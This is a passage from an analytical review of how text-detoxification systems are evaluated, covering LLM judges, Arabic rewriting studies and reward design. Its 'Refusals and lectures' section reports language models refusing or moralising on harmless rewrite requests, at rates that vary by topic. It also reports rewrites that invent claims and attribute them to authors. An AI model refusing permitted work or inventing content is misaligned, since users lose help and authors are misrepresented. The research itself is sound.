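The old joint score came last in all nine languages. In the four exceptions in the bottom row, the best score was the product of XCOMET and the toxicity score, without the embedding similarity. XCOMET alone seems to measure enough of the meaning in those languages. But in Arabic, German and Hindi, leaving out the similarity made the score significantly worse.

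A metric can agree better with the raters and still score copied text highly, because the raters also scored it generously. Under the 2024 scoring, an unchanged text should get 0.5 overall, and a metric that gives copies 0.475 is much closer to this than one that gives them 0.126. This may explain part of the improvement in agreement, since many of the rated rewrites were unchanged or barely changed.

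### Closeness to the toxic input

The 2024 method measures similarity to the toxic input alone. The combined similarity score also takes the reference into account, so the researchers expected it to follow the raters more closely. It did slightly worse than the 2024 method in five languages, including Amharic, Arabic, German and Hindi, and better in English, Spanish and Ukrainian. The paper describes the differences as generally insignificant.

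This may be because raters in these languages favour rewrites that stay close to the source. If so, the 2024 method correlates with their ratings because it has the same bias, and a metric with a lower correlation could be fairer.

A simpler explanation is that the raters saw the toxic text and the rewrite but not the reference. If a rewrite keeps the meaning but words it differently from the reference, a rater will accept it, but it will get a lower combined score. A score that compares the same two texts the rater saw avoids this error. But the old method didn't win in every language, as it should have if this were the only cause.

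Another possibility is that these languages had more outputs that were easy to judge. One Amharic entry left its inputs nearly unchanged, and the deletion baseline, with its short word lists, probably left many texts unchanged in Amharic, Arabic, German and Hindi. One German entry lost the meaning of nearly every text. Raters are right to say that an unchanged text keeps its meaning and that a ruined one does not. Similarity to the input predicts both judgments, even when raters are unbiased. The combined score, however, penalizes an unchanged text for differing from the reference.

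The quality of the references is a less promising explanation. Writers had deleted a lot in German, Hindi and Amharic, which might make comparison with the reference misleading, but they had deleted the most in Spanish, where the combined score helped.

Easy cases seem at least as likely a cause as biased raters. The ratings are public, so a researcher could check by recalculating the correlations without the unchanged and ruined rewrites. If similarity to the input still correlated best with the ratings among ordinary rewrites, the case for rater bias would be much stronger.

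### Asking language models instead

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* also asked several language models the raters' questions, including GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. In every language except Chinese, at least one model beat the new formula on toxicity. On meaning, the embeddings beat all the models in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. In all of these except Chinese, similarity to the input had also beaten the combined score. Both results would be expected if either biased raters or easy cases made closeness in wording a good predictor in those languages.

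The prompts use two examples to show what counts as the same meaning. One pairs "Why do you behave like an asshole?" with "Why do you act so bad?" and gives the answer "yes". The other pairs a sentence calling a political party "a gang of idiots" with one about people who "just dont know their stuff", and gives the answer "no". Both rewrites soften the insult into a mild criticism. The second also omits the party, which may be why the answer is "no", but the prompt gives the model no reason.

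The new formula's overall scores agreed with the raters more closely than those of any prompted model in seven languages, while GPT-4.1 mini's agreed most closely in Russian and Spanish. Combining XCOMET-lite with GPT-4.1 mini's toxicity judgements improved the agreement in five languages, and the paper recommends this combination.

On the human ratings from the 2022 Russian competition, however, the combination did worse than the formula. The formula also beat the language models on toxicity there, although nearly all of the models had beaten it on the 2024 Russian texts. The researchers call this surprising. The reason may be that raters in 2022 judged each rewrite by itself, while the models were prompted to compare it with the original, as in the 2024 competition. A judge's results on the same language can therefore depend on what the raters were asked.

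All of these models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, so the comparison gives little idea of how well the best models of late 2026 would do as judges.

### The judge of the 2025 competition

For their own judge, Dementieva and colleagues tried six ready-made models and trained two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They trained on 12,279 rated pairs, with a separate adapter for each question, and tested on 4,320. The trained Llama agreed best with the raters in most languages on both toxicity and meaning, and became the official judge. It had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of ratings as those in the test.

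The training failed for fluency. Raters labelled so few training pairs as not fluent that a model can be right 92% of the time by always answering "fluent", and both models learned to do that. The ready-made models did little better, with correlations below 0.35 in every language. The organisers therefore kept XCOMET, a translation metric, for fluency, so the "LLM-as-a-judge" ranking multiplies a language model's judgements of toxicity and meaning by the XCOMET score.

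The labels for toxicity and meaning were also mostly positive, though less so. A judge trained on them learns from relatively few examples of failure, which could make it approve rewrites too often.

The table shows the average joint scores of some of the entries under both methods.

| Entry | Older languages, automatic | Older languages, judge | New languages, automatic | New languages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
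| Human references | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| mT0 | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4 | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| Delete | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.525 |
| Back-translation | 0.481 | 0.458 | 0.342 | 0.254 |
| Copy | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.482 | 0.429 |

Copying scored 0.432 because the judge correctly rated identical texts as equally toxic, which earns 0.5, and as having the same meaning, which earns 1. XCOMET gave the copies an average of about 0.865 for fluency, and half of that is 0.432. The judge's ranking therefore keeps the half mark that the 2024 scoring gave to copies. In the six new languages, it put copying well ahead of back-translation.

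The judge still separates copying from real rewriting better than the automatic score does, because it gives real rewrites higher scores. Team SVATS's Amharic entry has the same scores as the copy on every measure, so the team probably left the texts unchanged. The entry ranked fourth of 14 teams on the automatic score and second from last with the judge.

In English, the judge also rated free rewording above deletion for preserving meaning, the opposite of the automatic similarity scores. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.768 on automatic similarity, but the judge rated 99.5% of its rewrites as having the same meaning. Deletion scored 0.882 on automatic similarity, higher than any team, but the judge gave it the lowest meaning score, 0.768. Crowd workers' ratings in 2024 had differed from the embedding-based scores in the same direction, so adding the reference to the similarity score does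 not seem to have solved the problem in English.

Small score differences between entries mean little. In Hindi, mT0 and the entries from jellyproll and sky.Duan have identical automatic scores to three decimal places, and jellyproll used mT0 for most languages, so the three probably contain the same rewrites. The judge still gave them different scores of 0.751, 0.759 and 0.747. In German, the top two teams scored 0.9191 and 0.9189, so the organisers had to print four decimal places to separate them.

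The size of the judged sample is unclear. Dementieva and colleagues report 100 texts per language, but 100 yes-or-no answers cannot produce a meaning score such as 0.997. All the published meaning scores would be possible with 600 answers.

### Machines above the human references

In five languages, the judge placed some entries clearly above the human references. The last column counts how many of the 20 other entries, including baselines, scored higher.

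| Language | References: less toxic | References: meaning kept | References: joint | Best entry: meaning kept | Best entry: joint | Entries above the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.993 | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.995 | 0.893 | 9 |
| Spanish | 0.964 | 0.870 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 7 |
| Russian | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.783 | 0.963 | 0.835 | 13 |
| Ukrainian | 0.984 | 0.843 | 0.780 | 0.890 | 0.791 | 4 |
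| Hebrew | 0.986 | 0.580 | 0.528 | 0.908 | 0.681 | 11 |

Dementieva and colleagues write that these systems "significantly outperformed even the human references". They attribute this to plentiful training data in some languages and the broad pretraining of language models in others. The references fell behind because of their lower scores for meaning preservation. They scored at least 0.964 for non-toxicity in every language, and outside English they had the best fluency scores in the table.

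The judge may be right about this in some cases, because human writers do drop content. In the Russian competition of 2022, raters found that only 82% of the human rewrites kept the content, close to the judge's 84%. In English, the judge's 96% matches the raters' figure from 2024, when raters also scored two systems above the references. A good language model may well now keep the details of an English sentence more reliably than a crowd worker paid a few cents.

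The judge's results for Hebrew are much less convincing. It classified 42% of the references as having a different meaning, although the annotators had explicit rules against omitting or adding content. Yet it classified 97.7% of the deletion baseline's outputs as preserving the meaning. The judge was trained on ratings in nine languages, not including Hebrew. No human ratings exist for the six new languages in this competition, so nobody has checked how well the judge performs in them.

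In Hebrew, the judge seems to have mostly measured closeness in wording. Calculated from the published tables for the 20 entries other than the references, the rank correlation between the automatic similarity score and the judge's marks for meaning is about 0.95 in Hebrew and close to zero in English. The score of an unchanged copy implies that the Hebrew references have an average similarity of only 0.62 to their inputs, the lowest of the fifteen languages. The writers evidently rephrased a lot, and a judge that understands Hebrew poorly would tend to mistake rephrasing for a change of meaning.

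So the result does not establish that people would prefer the machine rewrites. The judge also rated toxicity and meaning separately, as the raters had in 2024, and did not choose which of two rewrites was better overall. But the result does show that one person's rewrite is a poor upper limit for a score, since a careful system can keep more of the original than that person did.

### A year without the competition

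PAN replaced the detoxification task with a text watermarking task in 2026. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) call the detoxification task quite successful and explain that the organisers are taking time to analyse the lessons of its earlier editions. The field therefore got no new shared ranking that year, and the competition's most recent human ratings are from 2024.

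Researchers meanwhile continue to design their own scores. *AMEND* (2026), an October paper on a detoxification system of several cooperating models, uses neither a toxicity classifier nor embeddings. Style is 1 if the rewrite contains no word from a list of toxic words and 0 otherwise. Content is the single-word overlap with the ParaDetox reference, measured as F1. Fluency is based on simple checks of spacing, punctuation and leftover markers such as "[REMOVED]". The joint score is again the product of the three for each text, averaged over the 100 test texts.

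This system gives a copy of the input a score of zero if the list contains the offending word. That fixes the problem the 2025 metric made worse, but the system now favors deletion. For example, if the reference is "what a bad excuse for a reason" and the output is "what a excuse for a reason", all six words of the output appear in the seven-word reference, so the F1 is 2 · 6 / (6 + 7) = 0.92. The style score is 1, and the fluency checks have no obvious way to catch "a excuse". A faithful rewrite in other words, such as "that's a poor reason", shares only "a" and "reason" with the reference, so its F1 is 2 · 2 / (4 + 7) = 0.36.

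## Whether large language models still face the trade-off, 2025 to 2026

Older systems copied or deleted text partly because they had few other ways to say the same thing. A large language model can reword almost any sentence, so it might remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. The judge in the 2025 competition rated some machine rewrites above the human references, and in two studies from 2026 the trade-off seems to have almost disappeared.

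### 84,000 Arabic rewrites

The better evidence comes from *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 10,500 harmful posts from ten existing Arabic collections in Modern Standard Arabic and in the Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects. El-Haj prompted the models to keep the meaning, target, stance and criticism, and to write as the original author. Three native speakers then judged all eight rewrites of each of 300 posts, without knowing that machines had written them.

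| Rewrites | Offence removed | Meaning kept | New content | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, standard Arabic | 93% | 93% | 12% | 16.8 |
| Gemini, dialects | 92% | 89–92% | 14–18% | 16.3–16.8 |
| GPT-5, standard Arabic | 87% | 86% | 13% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5, dialects | 87–88% | 92% | 24–25% | 15.7–16.0 |

The raters agreed well (0.72 to 0.80), better than the Russian crowd workers did in 2022. The models reworded heavily. Their rewrites had a word overlap with the originals of only 0.20 to 0.29, compared with 0.56 for human rewrites from the Arabic competition data, though part of the difference comes from changing the dialect. Average embedding similarity was still 0.92 to 0.93. El-Haj concludes that substantial rewording need not change the meaning.

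The similarity scores add little evidence beyond the ratings. El-Haj used an embedding model from the E5 family, which tends to give even loosely related texts a cosine above 0.7, so a score of 0.92 is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. El-Haj also warns that a high cosine does not guarantee that a rewrite preserves sarcasm, the target or a subtle stance.

The ratings are stronger evidence, but they cover only rewrites that had already passed a check. El-Haj had the models try again whenever they refused, summarised the post, substantially changed its meaning or described it in the third person ("The speaker appears unhappy with the government's stance"). A native speaker then reviewed the results. El-Haj does not say how many outputs needed replacing, so the success rate on a first attempt is unknown, though probably lower than the ratings suggest.

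AraDetox also seems to include many posts that human writers would have declined to rewrite. Annotators for the 2024 competition judged only 56% of their Arabic candidates possible to rewrite, whereas every post in AraDetox has eight rewrites. The comparison is rough because the two sets of posts come from different sources. But either the models can rewrite texts that people can't, or El-Haj's raters were less strict about whether a rewrite kept the original meaning.

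### Added content

The published examples point to the looser idea. One post is the single word "donkeys". GPT-5's standard Arabic version describes people who lack the minimum of awareness and understanding, which is still an insult. Its Gulf Arabic version calls the readers' behaviour unacceptable and frustrating, although the post mentions no behaviour. Another post calls atheists cows. The Gulf Arabic rewrite adds a new accusation, that their thinking is superficial and their arguments always go round in circles. A third post tells a woman to eat excrement, "with my love", and the standard Arabic rewrite respectfully disagrees with her opinion.

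Once the insult was gone, each of these rewrites needed other content, so the model added it. A rewrite like this can keep everything else in the original and still attribute to the author something they didn't say.

El-Haj's raters judged separately whether a rewrite kept the original meaning and whether it added content, and they often found both. In Gulf Arabic, they found the meaning kept in 91.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and new content in 24.8%. These shares total 116.4%, so raters found both in at least 16.4% of judgements. El-Haj infers that the additions generally supplement the message. That is reasonable for a clarifying phrase, but an invented complaint about someone's behaviour adds a claim the original writer never made.

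The results look weaker if a successful rewrite must remove the offence, keep the meaning and add nothing. Based on the published percentages, GPT-5's success rate is between 54% and 75% in Gulf Arabic, and Gemini's is between 73% and 88% in standard Arabic, depending on how many rewrites fail more than one of these requirements.

GPT-5 added content more often than Gemini in the dialects, but about as often in standard Arabic. Its standard Arabic rewrites were shorter than the originals, which averaged 13.2 words, and lost meaning more often than any others. In the dialects, its rewrites were four or five words longer, kept the meaning more often and had nearly twice the rate of additions. Gemini's standard Arabic rewrites were long but had the fewest additions of all, so length alone does not cause additions.

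Over-softening is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. El-Haj ran three sentiment classifiers, which labelled 72% to 75% of the original posts negative. The share fell to between 49% and 60% for the rewrites in standard Arabic, although the prompt had asked the models to preserve sentiment, but stayed between 65% and 74% for those in dialect. Removing abuse should lower the share somewhat, and the formal register of standard Arabic may partly explain the drop. Still, the same models with the same instructions kept much more of the negative tone in dialect, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

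### Softer news and the meaning of entailment

In the second study, *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026), Inoshita used GPT-4.1-mini to soften 800 English news items. One mode replaced sensational words and returned a single neutral sentence. A stronger mode also added a second sentence of background information. An emotion classifier gave each text a "stimulus score", the sum of the probabilities it assigned to anger, fear and surprise. The average score fell by 13.1% in the first mode and 19.3% in the second.

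Inoshita then calculated the correlation between the reduction in a text's stimulus score and the rewrite's similarity to the original. It was −0.039 in the first mode and −0.046 in the second, so the amount of softening explains about 0.2% of the variation in similarity. Inoshita concludes that there is no trade-off and that softening and similarity can be controlled independently.

The correlation does not support this conclusion because it compares different texts, all softened under the same instructions. Whether there is a trade-off depends on what happens to the same text when a system softens it further. Some texts contain more removable exaggeration than others. For example, a sports report can lose the word "scorching" without losing any facts.

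In world news, rewriting in the first mode did not soften the text, and the average stimulus score was 0.659 before and 0.660 after. The emotion in these stories is part of the facts, since a report of an explosion has to mention the explosion, and the model was instructed to preserve every fact. A near-zero correlation can occur despite this conflict, because similarity stays high when the model fails to soften the text.

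The same study also measured entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. For example, "The shop closed on Friday after a fire" entails "The shop closed on Friday". Inoshita used a classifier to label whether the original entailed the rewrite, contradicted it, or did neither (neutral).

| Mode | Similarity | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
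|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.846 | 95.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Neutral sentence plus background | 0.827 | 27.8% | 68.6% | 3.6% |

Added text lowers entailment because the original has to support everything in the rewrite. If the rewrite reads "The shop closed on Friday. It had been open since 1950", the second sentence does not follow from the original, even if it is true. The pair is therefore neutral, however faithful the first sentence is.

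The model added a sentence because the prompt told it to, so the fall from 95.1% to 27.8% is not evidence that softening destroys meaning. The extra sentence lowered the average similarity by only 0.019, which shows how insensitive embedding similarity is to added content. AraDetox could therefore easily contain a great deal of invented content despite its similarity scores.

An original sentence still entails a rewrite that drops half its content, as the shop example shows. The 95.1% therefore means that the neutral sentences added little, but it does not measure how much they lost. Testing entailment in the opposite direction as well would catch omissions. The study used no human raters, and news reports are a much easier case than posts whose authors meant to offend.

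### GEM and a reward for both aims

Prompting leaves the model to balance toxicity reduction against meaning preservation. *Text Detoxification*, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, instead uses a method called GEM to train the model on an explicit balance between the two. The researchers applied GEM to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two fairly small models.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on human examples. They took a random 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs (2,186), dropped those whose two sentences had an embedding similarity below 0.5, and used the remaining 2,011. This filter removes rewrites that have drifted from the original, but it also removes good rewrites that use very different words.

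The second stage uses reinforcement learning and needs only toxic sentences. For each sentence x, the model writes four candidates, and each candidate y receives the reward

R(x, y) = λ · P(non-toxic | y) + SIM(x, y)

The method subtracts the average reward of the four candidates from each candidate's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards. Training then makes the above-average candidates more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage, so that it does not produce strange text that happens to score well.

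The researchers set λ to 5, which means that a gain of 0.2 in the probability of being non-toxic is worth as much as the whole similarity scale from 0 to 1. Take four candidates with invented scores:

| Candidate | P(non-toxic) | SIM | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Light edit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5.35 |
| Free rewording | 0.97 | 0.60 | 5.45 |
| Unrelated polite sentence | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.05 |

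The average is 4.28, so training would discourage only the copy and reinforce even the unrelated sentence. Multiplying the terms would have put that sentence's score near zero. In practice, the first stage makes such candidates unlikely. Once all four candidates are clearly non-toxic, their first terms are nearly equal, so which ones training reinforces depends on similarity.

The table compares GEM with three older systems on two sets of texts. The second set comes from the training project for DetoxLLM, and its references are ChatGPT's rewrites. Scores are out of 100.

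| System | ParaDetox: STA | ParaDetox: SIM | ParaDetox: J | DetoxLLM texts: STA | DetoxLLM texts: SIM | DetoxLLM texts: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 95.5 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 97.1 | 44.9 | 43.0 |
| YOPO | 82.3 | 89.4 | 62.6 | 51.4 | 91.1 | 39.3 |
| BART, trained on ParaDetox | 90.3 | 85.8 | 67.8 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 41.4 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 54.7 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 46.1 |
| GEM, Llama version | 96.0 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 83.3 | 51.3 |

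YOPO is the most conservative of these systems. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained only a short series of vectors placed before the input, which act like an instruction in invented words. They reported that average toxicity on ParaDetox fell from 0.775 to 0.213 and that the text largely kept its meaning. In the comparison with GEM, YOPO has the highest similarity on both sets but leaves nearly half of the DetoxLLM texts toxic.

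On ParaDetox, GEM scores higher than DetoxLLM on both non-toxicity and similarity. It also used different models for the reward and the final evaluation, which makes it harder to score well by exploiting a single classifier's mistakes. But among the four systems tested on the DetoxLLM texts, the higher a system's non-toxicity, the lower its similarity. GEM falls between the cautious systems and DetoxLLM on both scores, and the classifier still rates 29% of its rewrites toxic.

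The lead over the older BART model on ParaDetox is also fragile. The researchers tested nine variants of the Llama version, each with one setting changed or the filter removed, and eight scored below BART's 67.8. Raising λ from 1 to 5 showed the trade-off directly, increasing style accuracy from 92.9 to 96.0 and lowering similarity from 84.5 to 82.4. These changes nearly cancel when the scores are multiplied, and most of the gain in J came from fluency, which the reward does not include.

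The preprint of *Text Detoxification* reports no human ratings, so its claim that GEM outperforms human annotators rests on automatic scores that favour closeness to the input. On ParaDetox, the human references score lower on similarity than every system in the table except DetoxLLM.

### Whether DetoxLLM keeps little meaning

*Text Detoxification* says that DetoxLLM retains little of the original meaning. This conflicts with the findings of Khondaker and colleagues, whose raters gave about two thirds of DetoxLLM's rewrites of detoxifiable texts a grade that requires meaning equivalent to the original.

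The charge that DetoxLLM changes the message rests on its similarity scores of 59.2 on ParaDetox and 49.4 on its own texts. These scores show that it changes a lot of the wording, but they can't establish that the message changes, because ChatGPT's references score only 44.9 on the same measure. In the 2024 competition, raters also accepted freely reworded English sentences that had lower embedding similarity scores.

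The complaint is probably still partly right, since Gemini, as a judge in the later study of hate speech, rated DetoxLLM's outputs well below the ParaDetox model's for meaning preservation. But "little" is too strong, given the human grades. To settle the question, raters would have to grade both systems' rewrites of the same sentences.

### Telling the model which words are toxic

A cheaper way to control a model is to name the offending words. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, looked up each input in a list of toxic expressions for its language and put the matches into the prompt. They tested this in all 15 languages of the 2025 competition. These are the averages for two models that received no examples or further training:

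| Model | Prompt | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | With toxic words | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Plain | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | With toxic words | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The older GPT-3.5 improved on every metric. GPT-4.1-mini's similarity score rose and its non-toxicity score fell, which would be expected if it changed only the listed words and left other hostility in place. Its joint score rose by about a quarter, but the product of its average STA and SIM rose only from 0.61 to 0.63, so the gain came mainly from ChrF, which rewards rewrites that resemble the human reference.

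The experiment also changed two things at once. The plain prompt contains only an instruction to detoxify the sentence, while the other prompt also includes an instruction to keep the meaning and style similar. Some or all of the extra similarity could come from that instruction. Testing the plain prompt with that instruction added would have separated the two effects.

El Attar and colleagues used no human raters, and their examples show how badly the automatic score can misjudge a rewrite. One system changed "planet earth is fucking crazy" to "Planet earth is crazy", which matches the human reference except for a full stop, yet received a joint score of 0.0014. Similarity and ChrF must both be high for such a close match, so the classifier evidently still labelled the sentence toxic. Another low-scoring rewrite, also presented as acceptable, replaces "parasite" with "bad person".

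### Refusals and lectures

A model can also avoid the trade-off by declining the task. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify English posts from three collections. They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or added moral advice to an otherwise compliant rewrite. Another language model, Phi-4, classified the responses, and its labels agreed moderately to strongly with those of human annotators on a sample.

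Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection, and were highest on HateXplain, which contains many names of social groups. Im and colleagues call all these refusals false because a request to detoxify is harmless even when the text is not, but this is too simple for non-detoxifiable posts. The ParaDetox rates are clearer evidence of a fault, because models refused or moralised in 3.7% to 20.1% of cases even though people had managed to rewrite those sentences.

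Im and colleagues found that refusal rates varied by subject. Posts about nationality were refused 1.63 times as often as posts overall. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. People arguing about politics or religion would therefore get less help from such a system than users overall.

Translating English posts into Chinese, detoxifying the translations and translating them back into English reduced refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%. Im and colleagues say this preserves the content, but in the 2023 Russian study, translation lost the content of nearly half the texts.

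Training also seems to reduce refusals. In *Text Detoxification*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 213 of the 671 ParaDetox test sentences when prompted with five examples, but the paper mentions no refusals after GEM's two training stages.

Most of the models in these experiments were already old when the results appeared, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025. The best models of late 2026 may refuse less often and invent less content, but none of these studies tested them.

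### What an error costs

These errors matter less when the author receives the rewrite as a suggestion and can delete an invented complaint, restore a criticism that came out too mild or ignore a lecture. The main danger is that the author accepts a fluent rewrite without reading it closely. El Attar and colleagues want their models used for suggestions, not enforced corrections. A tool that only makes suggestions can stay close to the original, because an author who notices a remaining insult can still remove it.

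When an automatic filter rewrites a post, its errors appear under the author's name. If a platform rewrote 100,000 posts a day and added content as often as the models did in AraDetox, between 12,000 and 25,000 posts a day would contain statements their authors had not made. Moralising additions would be worse, because readers would think the author wrote the rebuke. Roblox's filter carries less of this risk because it rephrases only profanity and tells everyone in the chat when it does.

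Automatic rewriting can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. If it turns threats into polite complaints, the recipient has no reason to take precautions and no evidence to show the police. El-Haj warns that automatic rewriting may sanitise legitimate political expression or remove important evidence of abuse, and recommends human oversight.

When rewrites are used as training data, no author has to approve them and no recipient will act on them, so one odd addition among thousands of texts does little harm. Engineers can also leave out any text that the model refuses to rewrite. Repeated errors matter more because the model trained on the rewrites learns from them.

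*Detoxification for LLM*, a paper from April 2026, tests this use with a method called HSPD. A language model rewrites each toxic text while a much smaller model, trained on toxic text, predicts the same next word. The method measures the difference δ between their two sets of probabilities and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The method then lowers the scores of the words that the toxic model scores highest relative to the rewriting model. A larger α suppresses more words, and each one more strongly. Finally, it generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of non-toxicity and similarity.

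The researchers trained an older model, GPT2-XL, on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then had it continue toxic prompts 25 times each, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. The rate was 0.54 for the original model, 0.42 for the best earlier methods and 0.18 for HSPD. A smaller experiment separated the two parts of the method:

| Suppresses toxic words | Picks the best of three rewrites | Similarity of the rewrites | Toxicity rate of the trained model |
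|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.845 | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.866 | 0.48 |
| Yes | No | 0.847 | 0.26 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.869 | 0.28 |

Suppression cut the toxicity rate by nearly half without reducing similarity, which is some of the best evidence that a better method can reduce toxicity without hurting meaning preservation. However, in the main experiment, the variety of word pairs in the trained model's continuations fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22, and according to the paper, rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone. The paper reports no systematic human evaluation of the rewrites.

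The toxicity figures also need some caution, because the same classifier, Detoxify, helped select the rewrites and scored the trained model. One of the published rewrites still has a narrator who feels uneasy whenever a Black man enters the bookshop. A model trained on such texts can learn the prejudice without the rude words, and the classifier would be less likely to detect it.
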